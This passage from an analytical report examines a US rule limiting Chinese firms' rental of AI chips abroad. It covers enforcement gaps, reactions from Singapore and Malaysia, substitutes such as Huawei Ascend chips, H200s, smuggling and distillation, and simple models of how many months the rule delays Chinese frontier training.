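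A company with a Singaporean address and Malaysian directors can still be funded by a Chinese parent. National Law Review notes that BIS extended the checks to indirect ownership and control so that companies could not escape the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. BIS probably had in mind companies like Megaspeed, which split off from a Chinese gaming company. The checks are broader than the licence requirement, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A firm with a Chinese minority shareholder might therefore appear in the supplier's records even though renting to it does not require a licence.

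Ownership checks also do not identify everyone who uses the chips. A legitimate company can resell its capacity, and a broker may not know the final user. Katten recommends that operators pay particular attention to opaque resellers, require customers to state how they will use the chips, include contract terms that ban resale to restricted users, and keep the right to audit and suspend customers. These precautions are sensible, but an operator that gets most of its income from one large tenant has a strong reason not to audit that tenant.

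Inspectors can count servers and read serial numbers, which may show whether chips have gone missing, but they cannot tell from the machines who logs in to them from another country. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that BIS carried out an on-site check at Megaspeed in June 2025, but the Commerce Department did not put the company on its Entity List until November 2026. A large site's total electricity use would also reveal little about whether a tenant had exceeded the threshold, because the chips in a rental just below it draw about 3 per cent of the 18 megawatts that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary leased from one landlord.

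Billing and access records are more useful because they show how many chips each customer had and for how long. BIS would need trained staff to request the records, compare them with ownership information and follow up on gaps, often with a foreign government's help. It now also has to review licences for the five added countries, applications from existing data centres before 17 February, monthly shipment reports and filings for recommender systems. Unless BIS has enough licensing officers and investigators for this work, it will probably concentrate on the largest clusters. That would still restrict frontier training, because clusters big enough for it are hard to hide and usually depend on a few well-known suppliers. Smaller breaches would be much harder to catch.

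More staff would not help if senior officials disagreed about whether to act. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never before seen other parts of the government write a BIS rule, as the Treasury and the National Security Council did here. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that several departments had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months but that the decision belonged to Commerce. Commerce, which is responsible for enforcing the rule, was therefore slower to act in the most prominent case than other departments wanted.

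### Responses from governments and data centres

China's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of interfering in China's trade with other countries and breaking understandings between the two governments. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, promised "necessary measures" but did not specify them. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing a loophole.

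Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 17 November that his government does not enforce other countries' export controls but can facilitate American checks in Singapore, because it tracks how local data centres use advanced chips. He was less worried about goods that only pass through Singapore on paper. Head Topics reports that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, while only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there. The same day, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, agreed with Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, to work on arrangements that would keep advanced chips available to trusted users in Singapore.

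The Straits Times expects the licence requirement to divide Singapore's market in two, with American cloud companies able to import chips more easily than local companies can. It also expects all data centres there to audit who owns their clients. A local company could lose business even if it had no Chinese customers, because a buyer that needed more chips quickly might prefer a provider that didn't have to wait for a licence.

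Malaysia has more to lose, because its data-centre industry has grown partly on Chinese demand. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data-centre and cloud projects, about 35 per cent of all the investment it approved. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply with the rule, and The Vanguard USA reports that he plans to make them disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. These disclosures could help find chips that never reached their supposed destination, but they would not identify who uses chips remotely.

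Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" in an interview on 25 November, but played down the effect on the industry. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* also cites a worst-case estimate by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, that the restrictions could reduce economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027. The estimate assumes that data centres face six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. Many Malaysian data centres mainly serve Western cloud companies or run ordinary websites and business software, so the losses would probably fall on a small number of operators.

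By late November, investors in Johor had begun to distinguish between those operators. Samuel Tan, who heads a property consultancy there, told The Straits Times that they were still putting money into the market, but more selectively. Katten advises lenders to check export-control risk before lending and to address it in their loan terms. A bank that did so could make operators screen tenants more strictly than BIS has the staff to enforce, because an operator that broke the rule would risk defaulting on its loan as well as a government penalty.

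## What could replace compute lost abroad

If BIS refuses most licences, Chinese developers could lose the greater part of the 1.2 million H100 equivalents that, on ChinaTalk's estimate, they were renting abroad in November 2026. The damage depends on substitution, meaning the share of the lost compute that a developer can replace within a given time, for a given workload, without ending up with a worse model:

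substitution = (added compute × relative usefulness) ÷ lost compute

Suppose a developer loses 10,000 H100 equivalents and within six months obtains Huawei chips rated at 8,000 H100 equivalents. The new chips would replace 40 per cent of the lost compute if they were used for training at half the utilisation of the lost chips, and 80 per cent if they were used for inference and served users as efficiently as the lost chips did.

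Compute replaces what a developer loses abroad only if it adds to what the developer would otherwise have had. Chips it would have bought anyway don't count, and moving chips from another job leaves that job with less compute. The loss also grows over time, because Chinese companies' overseas leasing was growing quickly. The new licence requirement doesn't cover small foreign rentals or data centres in the United States, but most of the replacement would have to come from chips in China or from methods that need fewer chips.

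### Huawei's chips

Huawei's flagship AI chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly half as many as an H100, according to Epoch AI. It comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly, and China makes very little of it. The 950PR therefore probably uses slower memory that is easier to get, and it moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second, compared with 4 terabytes for the 950DT, which has HBM.

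Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100 equivalents Epoch expects from Nvidia. The table breaks down Huawei's total by chip type, using each chip's speed.

| Chip | Likely source of memory | Chips made in 2026 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
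| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) provide about 120,000 H100 equivalents, a tenth of what Chinese companies were renting abroad. Huawei's 910C chips depend on foreign HBM. Chinese firms bought roughly 13 million stacks of it before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the remaining stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would reach only about 1 million H100 equivalents a year by 2028.

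The 950PR is mainly an inference chip. During inference, a model first reads the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes its answer one token at a time, which requires repeatedly reading the parameters from memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage, where slow memory does less harm. Demand for the chip rose after DeepSeek released V4, a model optimised for Ascend chips, in April 2026. Alibaba and Tencent offered V4 on their clouds within hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

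Chinese chips have less of a track record in training. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. It is now reportedly training V5 on Ascends, although in September 2026 Inc. Russia, a business site, still listed it among the developers that train on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek may have switched since, or may use both. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, mostly because of software, but will accept the extra cost of Chinese ones when they have to.

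Huawei can already put enough chips in one place for a large run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 910B and 910C chips equal to 81,000 H100s. If they averaged 20 per cent of their full 16-bit speed, half the rate assumed earlier for Nvidia chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (81,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.2) ≈ 6.2 million seconds ≈ 10 weeks

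Repeating Grok 4's training run would take about a year, assuming that one developer gets the whole site, the network is fast enough for a single job, and the run doesn't keep failing. For a model of the size Chinese developers have released so far, reliable software therefore looks like a bigger obstacle than the number of chips. For the next size up, the number of chips is a problem too, because the site has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

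Very little of Huawei's output would add to the compute Chinese companies already planned to use, though. Its forecast of $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026 rested on orders already received from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which also rent chips abroad. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs, half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 production, at a site in Inner Mongolia. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites a Bloomberg report that the site could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. A competitor that lost its chips in Malaysia would have to outbid DeepSeek for Huawei's chips or wait for them.

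Other Chinese chipmakers could supply some of the shortfall. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that both companies expect to gain market share as Nvidia retreats. But Cambricon and the other chipmakers compete with Huawei for the same Chinese memory. If Huawei makes about 80 per cent of China's AI compute, as Epoch AI assumes, the others together would add about 220,000 H100 equivalents in 2026.

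### Why estimates of Chinese output differ

Published estimates can look further apart than they are because some count finished chips and others count dies, the pieces of silicon inside them. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026, including dies in stock, as summarised in MEXC News' *Huawei's aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia's market dominance*. Each 910C contains two dies, so 1.6 million would make at most 800,000 of them. The Wall Street Journal's later figure of 1.5 million, reported in UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* ("Huawei fights back, aiming to double AI chip shipments"), is for finished chips and matches Epoch AI's.

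A deeper disagreement concerns which component runs out first. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would have enough capacity by the end of 2025 to stop being the bottleneck, and that at most 20,000 wafers a month could yield millions of dies. A rough calculation supports the general point. About 150 of the Ascend 950's dies fit on a wafer. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 per cent of small phone chips come out usable, and the same density of defects would leave about 35 per cent of these larger dies usable. At two dies per chip:

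20,000 × 12 × 150 × 0.35 ÷ 2 ≈ 6 million chips a year

That is four times Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, even though Epoch's estimate ignores packaging failures. Counting processors therefore gives a far higher number than counting memory. Since a chip needs both, the memory count is the better guide for the next two years.

At the low end, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That implies a starting point below 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's output, compared with Epoch AI's figure of almost 4 per cent for 2026. Foreign memory could explain much of the difference. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate falls to about 0.5 per cent if it counts only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The choice of year also matters, because Nvidia's production is growing fast.

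Speed comparisons between Nvidia and Huawei chips depend on the number format. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 at 4 bits. At 8 bits, Nvidia's B200 is about 4.5 times as fast as the 950. The Wall Street Journal says Nvidia's best chip is about four times as powerful as Huawei's.

Forecasts for 2030 vary most. In an optimistic case where China produces 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM, Epoch AI found that Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents that year. That would be far more than in 2026 but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that Chinese chips are two years behind American ones and that their sole problem is production capacity. He expects the shortage to last through 2028 and ease in about five years.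 He is more optimistic than Epoch AI about chip quality but agrees with it about timing.

### Nvidia's H200

Nvidia's H200 is the closest replacement for the rented chips. It has the same TPP as an H100 and more memory, and it runs the code that developers already use abroad, so it suits experiments, final training and inference.

President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. Since 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The main conditions are:

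- the sale must not delay orders from American customers or use up factory capacity that they need
- the product's total exports to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what American customers have received
- an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment
- the buyer must screen remote users, and the exporter must list any in China and several other countries
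- a buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on models trained on them to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees

Chips imported into the United States on the way to China also carry a 25 per cent tariff. The H200 policy doesn't help a Chinese company replace lost compute in a Malaysian data centre, because BIS still presumes denial of licences for Chinese-owned buyers outside China. American policy therefore allows Chinese companies to buy H200s only in China, where Beijing has discouraged such purchases.

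*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, estimates that US export policy could permit up to one million chips. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts each company's allowance at up to 100,000. But Beijing let in the first deliveries only in August 2026 and required most of each allowance to stay outside the mainland. The chips have piled up in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would draw 420 megawatts before cooling.

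Reuters reported 600,000 H200 chips in storage there in November, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. The stored total is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips in that quarter, the average price would have been $4,000, far too low for an H200. Either many of the sales fall in other quarters or the reported stock is too high.

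If the figure is right, Beijing could replace half of the rented compute by letting the chips into China, and no other substitute could arrive as quickly. The current allocation is enough for experiments and fine-tuning. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take almost ten months on 10,000 H200s and one month on 100,000.

The stock may not grow. On 17 November, the day after Washington announced the new rental rule, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping H200 chips to China. She gave no reason and, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, did not say whether the halt was permanent. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's Rubin chips, so even a full release would leave Chinese developers short of the hardware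 they were negotiating to rent.

### Chips already in China

Developers can also reassign chips in China from other work. If chips rented abroad were a fifth of all the compute available to Chinese companies, as in ChinaTalk's November model, about 4.8 million H100 equivalents were in China, and a quarter of them could do as much arithmetic as the lost chips. Large training runs would require a larger share, because rented compute made up a third of the total in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. To replace it, developers would have to reassign half of the domestic compute in clusters of that size.

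Small domestic clusters can take over many of the experiments, but not a final training run. Moving inference to other chips could free the most compute for training. A company could serve its users from Chinese chips or H20s and use its faster Nvidia chips for training.

This trade can make the service worse for users, as it did when DeepSeek limited document length. It is also harder for a company such as MiniMax, whose inference costs are growing so fast that it may need any spare chips to serve customers.

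### Smuggled chips

The stock in China includes smuggled chips, and nobody knows how many. For 2024, CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives central estimates of 159,000 H100 equivalents for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025. ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 is 312,000. Epoch AI arrives at a higher figure partly because it assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells, which provide more compute per chip.

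The ranges are wide mainly because some smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggling. It checked the result by making two separate estimates of the total, one from chips that left legitimate supply chains (about 530,000 by the end of 2025) and one from sales inside China (about 700,000). The two estimates agree fairly well, but both ranges extend above 1.5 million.

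Smuggling could replace lost compute only if it increased, because developers would have had the chips smuggled at the 2025 rate anyway. To replace 1.2 million H100 equivalents within a year, smuggling would have to reach about 1.7 million, three and a half times the 2025 estimate. The rental rule raises the reward for smuggling, but it also adds new licence and reporting requirements for shipments to Southeast Asia. Epoch AI thinks recent prosecutions may also have reduced smuggling.

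Smuggled Nvidia chips run the same code as rented ones and are good for experiments. They help with a frontier training run only if one buyer can gather many thousands of the same type, which is difficult when many orders are for a few hundred.

### Better methods and other companies' models

A developer can also try to get the same model from less compute. If it loses a fraction *f* of its compute, its methods have to become more efficient by a factor of:

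1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

A developer that loses a fifth of its compute needs methods 1.25 times as efficient to make up for the loss, and one that loses a third needs methods 1.5 times as efficient. These figures are not extreme, since the field has produced gains like Chinchilla's. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes growing use of Chinese models designed to need little compute.

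Better methods make up for lost chips only to the extent that they improve more than they would have without the restriction. A chip shortage may lead to some extra improvement, as it did in the design of DeepSeek V3. It can also slow improvement, because a company that gives up experiments to protect its next final training run may have weaker methods for the run after that. Chinese developers also publish many of their methods, so American companies can apply them to much larger clusters. A better method can therefore restore a developer's own progress without bringing it closer to the leaders.

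Training on another model's output, often called distillation, also saves compute. The developer sends questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, discards those that fail a check and trains its own model on the rest. If that model solves a certain kind of programming problem once in a hundred attempts, reinforcement learning would take about a hundred attempts to produce one success to learn from. A stronger model that succeeds half the time would need about two, and those would run on its provider's chips.

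Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, suits the later stages of training and can replace some of the experiments needed to build practice tasks. It is a poor replacement for pretraining. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, the 13 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting would contain 26 billion tokens, less than 0.2 per cent of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. Distillation also requires an adequate pretrained model to start from, and the new model tends to learn the mistakes of the model it copies. The copied model's owner can block accounts once it notices the copying, so a developer that relies on distillation depends on foreign companies much as one renting compute in Johor does.

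### Whether restriction speeds up Chinese chipmaking

Critics argue that export controls help China's chipmakers by giving them customers. The rental rule would have this effect only if the chipmakers are short of customers now, or if more orders would raise output sooner than state support already does. Developers would also have to replace their rented chips with Chinese ones rather than H200s or smuggled Blackwells.

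Huawei already has plenty of customers. Before November, it had raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent, citing a component shortage, and the price of the 950PR had risen by about 20 per cent. When a manufacturer can't fill its existing orders, a new order mostly raises the price or delays someone else's. IFP makes a similar argument about selling American chips to China. It argues that controls on chipmaking equipment hold back Chinese supply, and that the Chinese government can create demand for domestic chips whatever the US allows.

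Beijing was pushing companies towards domestic chips long before the rental rule. Asia Times reported that after Washington approved the H200, Chinese authorities asked large technology companies to consider domestic chips first. According to UDN's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, regulators privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia, and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned large users that anyone who refused Chinese chips was a traitor. Officials had taken offence when US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep it dependent on American technology.

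But this pressure applied to purchases at home, and companies could avoid it by renting in Singapore or Johor. The rental rule blocks much of that renting, so it probably pushes some additional training work towards Huawei. Huawei is likely to benefit through better software before it produces more chips. Epoch AI describes how Nvidia improves its chips and programs by learning from the faults that frontier developers find. If Alibaba and ByteDance had to train flagship models on Ascends, Huawei would get the same kind of help from more engineers than DeepSeek can provide, and those engineers could start with the chips Huawei has already sold.

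Money has less effect on production because the missing inputs take years to build. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could process about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 100,000 by the end of 2028. China's chipmakers plan to increase their monthly output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. Both expansions were under way before the rental rule. Higher profits could help pay for them but could not buy the most advanced lithography machines, which US controls keep out of China. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese substitutes for those machines until after 2030, and analysts cited by UDN say catching up with existing technology will take at least ten years.

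Some in the industry disagree. In August 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions on compute, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei sells chips, so he had an interest in making that claim. Two of its customers, Alibaba and ByteDance, later applied to buy more than a million H200s, which suggests otherwise.

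## How much a restriction slows frontier training

People who expect the rental rule to hold back Chinese frontier models for a long time are relying on four claims:

- Chinese developers do a large share of their computing on chips they rent abroad.
- They can replace only a little of that compute.
- Having less compute slows their progress.
- The loss falls on frontier development and not on other work, such as recommending videos.

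If any of these four assumptions is badly wrong, the restriction delays frontier training only briefly. Each can be partly true, so it helps to estimate numerically how far each one holds.

### A formula for the delay

Suppose a developer's compute grows by a factor *g* every year. The developer loses a share *s* of its compute and replaces a share *r* of the loss, which leaves it with 1 − *s*(1 − *r*) of what it would have had. If its compute then keeps growing at the same rate, the delay is the time that growth takes to cancel the loss:

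delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − *s*(1 − *r*))) ÷ ln(*g*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Take a developer that loses 40 per cent of its compute, replaces none of it and otherwise triples its compute every year. These inputs are only illustrative:

ln(1 ÷ 0.6) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 0.47 years ≈ 5.6 months

If the developer replaces half the loss, the delay falls to 2.4 months. Fast growth shortens the delay because a developer tripling its compute every year soon passes its old level again.

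Published estimates give a range for each input. ChinaTalk's November model puts rented chips at a fifth of China's compute, or a third of the compute suitable for frontier training. The Institute for Progress expects China's total compute to grow from 4.6 million H100 equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. If the interval is a year, the annual growth factor is about 1.9. Epoch AI's fivefold annual growth for the world's largest training runs is a high upper limit. The table gives the delay in months.

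| Share lost | Share of the loss replaced | Growth of 1.9 a year | Growth of 3 a year | Growth of 5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | None | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| One fifth | Half | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| One third | None | 7.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| One third | Half | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 40 per cent | None | 9.5 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| 40 per cent | Half | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

The slowest growth rate is probably the most realistic, because it comes from a forecast of Chinese compute and developers short of chips would struggle to sustain fivefold growth. At that rate, losing between a fifth and a third of total compute causes a delay of two to eight months. The length of the delay depends about as much on the assumed growth rate as on the share of compute lost.

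### How much compute the rule would remove

Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that the Institute for Progress estimates remote access at nearly a quarter of China's compute supply today. The institute expects that share to reach about a third by the end of 2027. The increase is consistent with ServerNews's figures for rented compute, which rise from 1 million H100 equivalents this year to 2.8 million at the end of next year. A restriction therefore removes more compute in 2027 than it would have in 2026, including many chips that Chinese companies have not started to use.

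The rule will not stop all of China's compute rental. ChinaTalk has published the most detailed forecast of the rule's effect, which counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. It measures the effect in "months of compute delay", meaning how much later Chinese companies reach a given level of compute than they would have without the rule. For every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops, the forecast delay at the end of 2028 grows by a bit more than a month.

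The six months of AI lead in the article's title would correspond to stopping a little over half of the rented compute. Stopping all of it would cause a delay of a little over ten months if the relationship stayed linear. In the formula above, with growth of 1.9 times a year, a delay that long would require losing about 40 per cent of total compute. Rented compute could reach that share by 2028 if it kept growing faster than the rest.

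About half the spread in ChinaTalk's results comes from uncertainty about how much the rule stops in practice. ChinaTalk thinks the rule's wording covers nearly all visible rented compute, so this uncertainty is mainly about licences and evasion. BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year and has published no criteria for judging them. Chris McGuire, an analyst whom ChinaTalk quotes, warned that a broad reading of the exception for recommender systems could make it "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

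Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the rule to end most Chinese developers' remote access, and some early evidence supports him. Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The region now has more computing capacity than customers for it, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

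Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal, in the article that Hindustan Times republished, that Chinese companies were looking into renting data centres in the United States and Europe through local entities without obvious Chinese ties. They called such arrangements risky and said that clusters big enough to train new models would be hard to find. Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent in Europe, but a large rental for training avoids the licence requirement only if the data centre is in the United States.

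The formula's result also depends on how much of the lost capacity developers can replace. The 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong could make up for half of the chips rented abroad if Beijing released them, but Huawei's 2026 output with Chinese high-bandwidth memory equals only a tenth of what is rented abroad. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that capacity in China could not make up the company's shortfall. Paul Triolo told Lin that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

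The bank UBS is more optimistic and thinks domestic chipmakers could supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent last year. But that share can rise because imports fall, so it does not measure how many usable chips a developer can buy.

### When growth slows as well

Rented compute was growing faster than the rest of China's compute, so losing it would also slow later growth, which the formula leaves out. In the Institute for Progress's figures, China's compute without rentals grows from 3.6 million to 6 million H100 equivalents, a factor of 1.67 instead of 1.9. If China lost all its rented compute at once and replaced none of it, it would at first be 4.5 months behind where it would have been. The slower growth would add two and a half months for every year it lasted, bringing the delay to seven months after one year and nearly ten after two.

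Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, look at what slower compute growth does to the models themselves. They measure progress by time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that this doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their theory, time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of the methods *A*. Methods improve through experiments, which use compute *E*:

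*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

rate of change of *A* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

A positive *β* means that each further proportional improvement is harder to find. Both compute and time horizon have grown at steady exponential rates. If training and experiments also keep their shares of total R&D compute, the growth rate of time horizon is proportional to that of compute. For China, a drop in the compute growth factor from 1.9 to 1.67 is a 21 per cent slowdown on a logarithmic scale, so a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about nine months.

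Small differences in growth add up to long delays in reaching distant milestones. Whitfill and colleagues ran their model with OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. The projected date for agents to complete month-long tasks moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay was seven years.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same methods. Time horizon rose with training compute along a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes, and a single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation. This supports the link between training compute and time horizon, but because methods didn't vary within each family, the test doesn't cover the more doubtful half of the theory, the link between experiments and better methods. The main version of the theory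 also leaves out researchers' labour.

China's situation also differs from the theory because a company behind the frontier can adopt methods that others discovered, so its progress may depend less on its own experiments than OpenAI's does.

### Protecting the final run

A developer that loses compute can choose which work to cut. Suppose it has 100 units, uses 10 for the final training run, and loses 40. If it still gives the final run 10 units, the compute for everything else, including experiments, falls from 90 units to 50, a cut of 44 per cent. The final run finishes on time, but losing experiments sets back a later model, whose methods they would have improved.

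In general, if the final run takes a share *f* of compute, protecting it shrinks the other work by:

*s*(1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

With Denain and Wu's figure of 22.6 per cent for MiniMax, a 40 per cent loss would cut the other work by 52 per cent. The cut is much deeper if the developer also maintains its service to users. If that service took 40 of the 100 units, experiments and other research would drop from 50 units to 10.

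Chinese companies short of compute have cut service to users instead, as DeepSeek did in November. The Wall Street Journal reported that Moonshot suspended new subscriptions shortly after releasing Kimi K3 in July and apologised in October for limiting usage after an update. The Moonshot cases predate the rule, so they show how developers ration compute in a shortage, not the rule's effects.

A developer can protect its final training run only if it keeps chips suitable for that run. A company whose only large cluster was in Johor could not make up for losing it by cancelling experiments on scattered domestic clusters. ChinaTalk's estimate for large clusters therefore matters. If compute grows by a factor of 1.9 a year, losing a third of the compute suitable for frontier training delays training by 7.6 months, compared with 4.2 months for losing a fifth of all compute.

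The burden also differs greatly between companies. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other income, probably hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips, and have priority for the best Chinese chips. Moonshot, which rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers, could lose far more than a third.

### How much experiments matter

A 44 per cent cut in experiment compute may slow the improvement of methods by less than 44 per cent, because researchers can plan their trials more carefully, run them on smaller models and drop the least promising. How far this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (*σ*), which measures how easily one can replace the other. If *σ* is above 1, they are substitutes, and extra effort by researchers makes up for much of the missing compute. If *σ* is 0, a company needs both in fixed proportions.

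Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate *σ* from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They were asking whether AI systems that do research could rapidly improve themselves without extra chips, but the same number bears on a developer that has lost chips. Their method relies on relative prices. Computing became much cheaper compared with researchers' wages over the decade, so the more companies raised their compute per employee in response, the easier substitution must be:

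ln(compute ÷ staff) = *σ* × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

This gives a *σ* of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, which assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of frontier models. Its compute input is the number of such experiments a company can run, calculated as research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. Individual operations became cheaper, but frontier runs grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive. In this version, *σ* is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

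If compute and labour start with equal weight and experiment compute falls by 44 per cent, total research effort falls by about 23 per cent when *σ* is 2.58. When *σ* is zero, it falls by the full 44 per cent, however many researchers the company hires.

The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and many of the wage figures came from job advertisements and similar sources. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on reported figures for OpenAI in 2024.

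Using the wrong fraction would not change *σ*, as long as the true fraction stayed constant. If the true fraction changed over time, both results could be wrong. The second is especially fragile, because the number of frontier experiments is the ratio of research compute to training compute, and that ratio is assumed never to change. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". It is therefore poor evidence that large experiments are indispensable, though the idea is plausible.

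Later work has not settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiment compute, inference compute, training compute and labour as separate potential bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experiments limit progress, but leaves experiments out of its model. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker later modelled experiment compute as the only input to better methods, partly to simplify the theory.

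ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees little reason to expect companies with less compute to find better methods faster than companies with more. His view and the research slowdowns that engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba described both count against the suggestion, sometimes made by critics of export controls, that scarcity makes Chinese developers more inventive.

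### From months of compute to months of capability

A seven-month delay in getting compute does not necessarily put a developer's models seven months behind, because capability also depends on methods and on what the developer can learn from others.

The Institute for Progress has estimated how compute translates into a lead. According to ChinaTalk, it finds that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent, and that this should put them about 13 months ahead. If every doubling of compute is worth the same number of months, the extra gap from losing a third of Chinese compute is:

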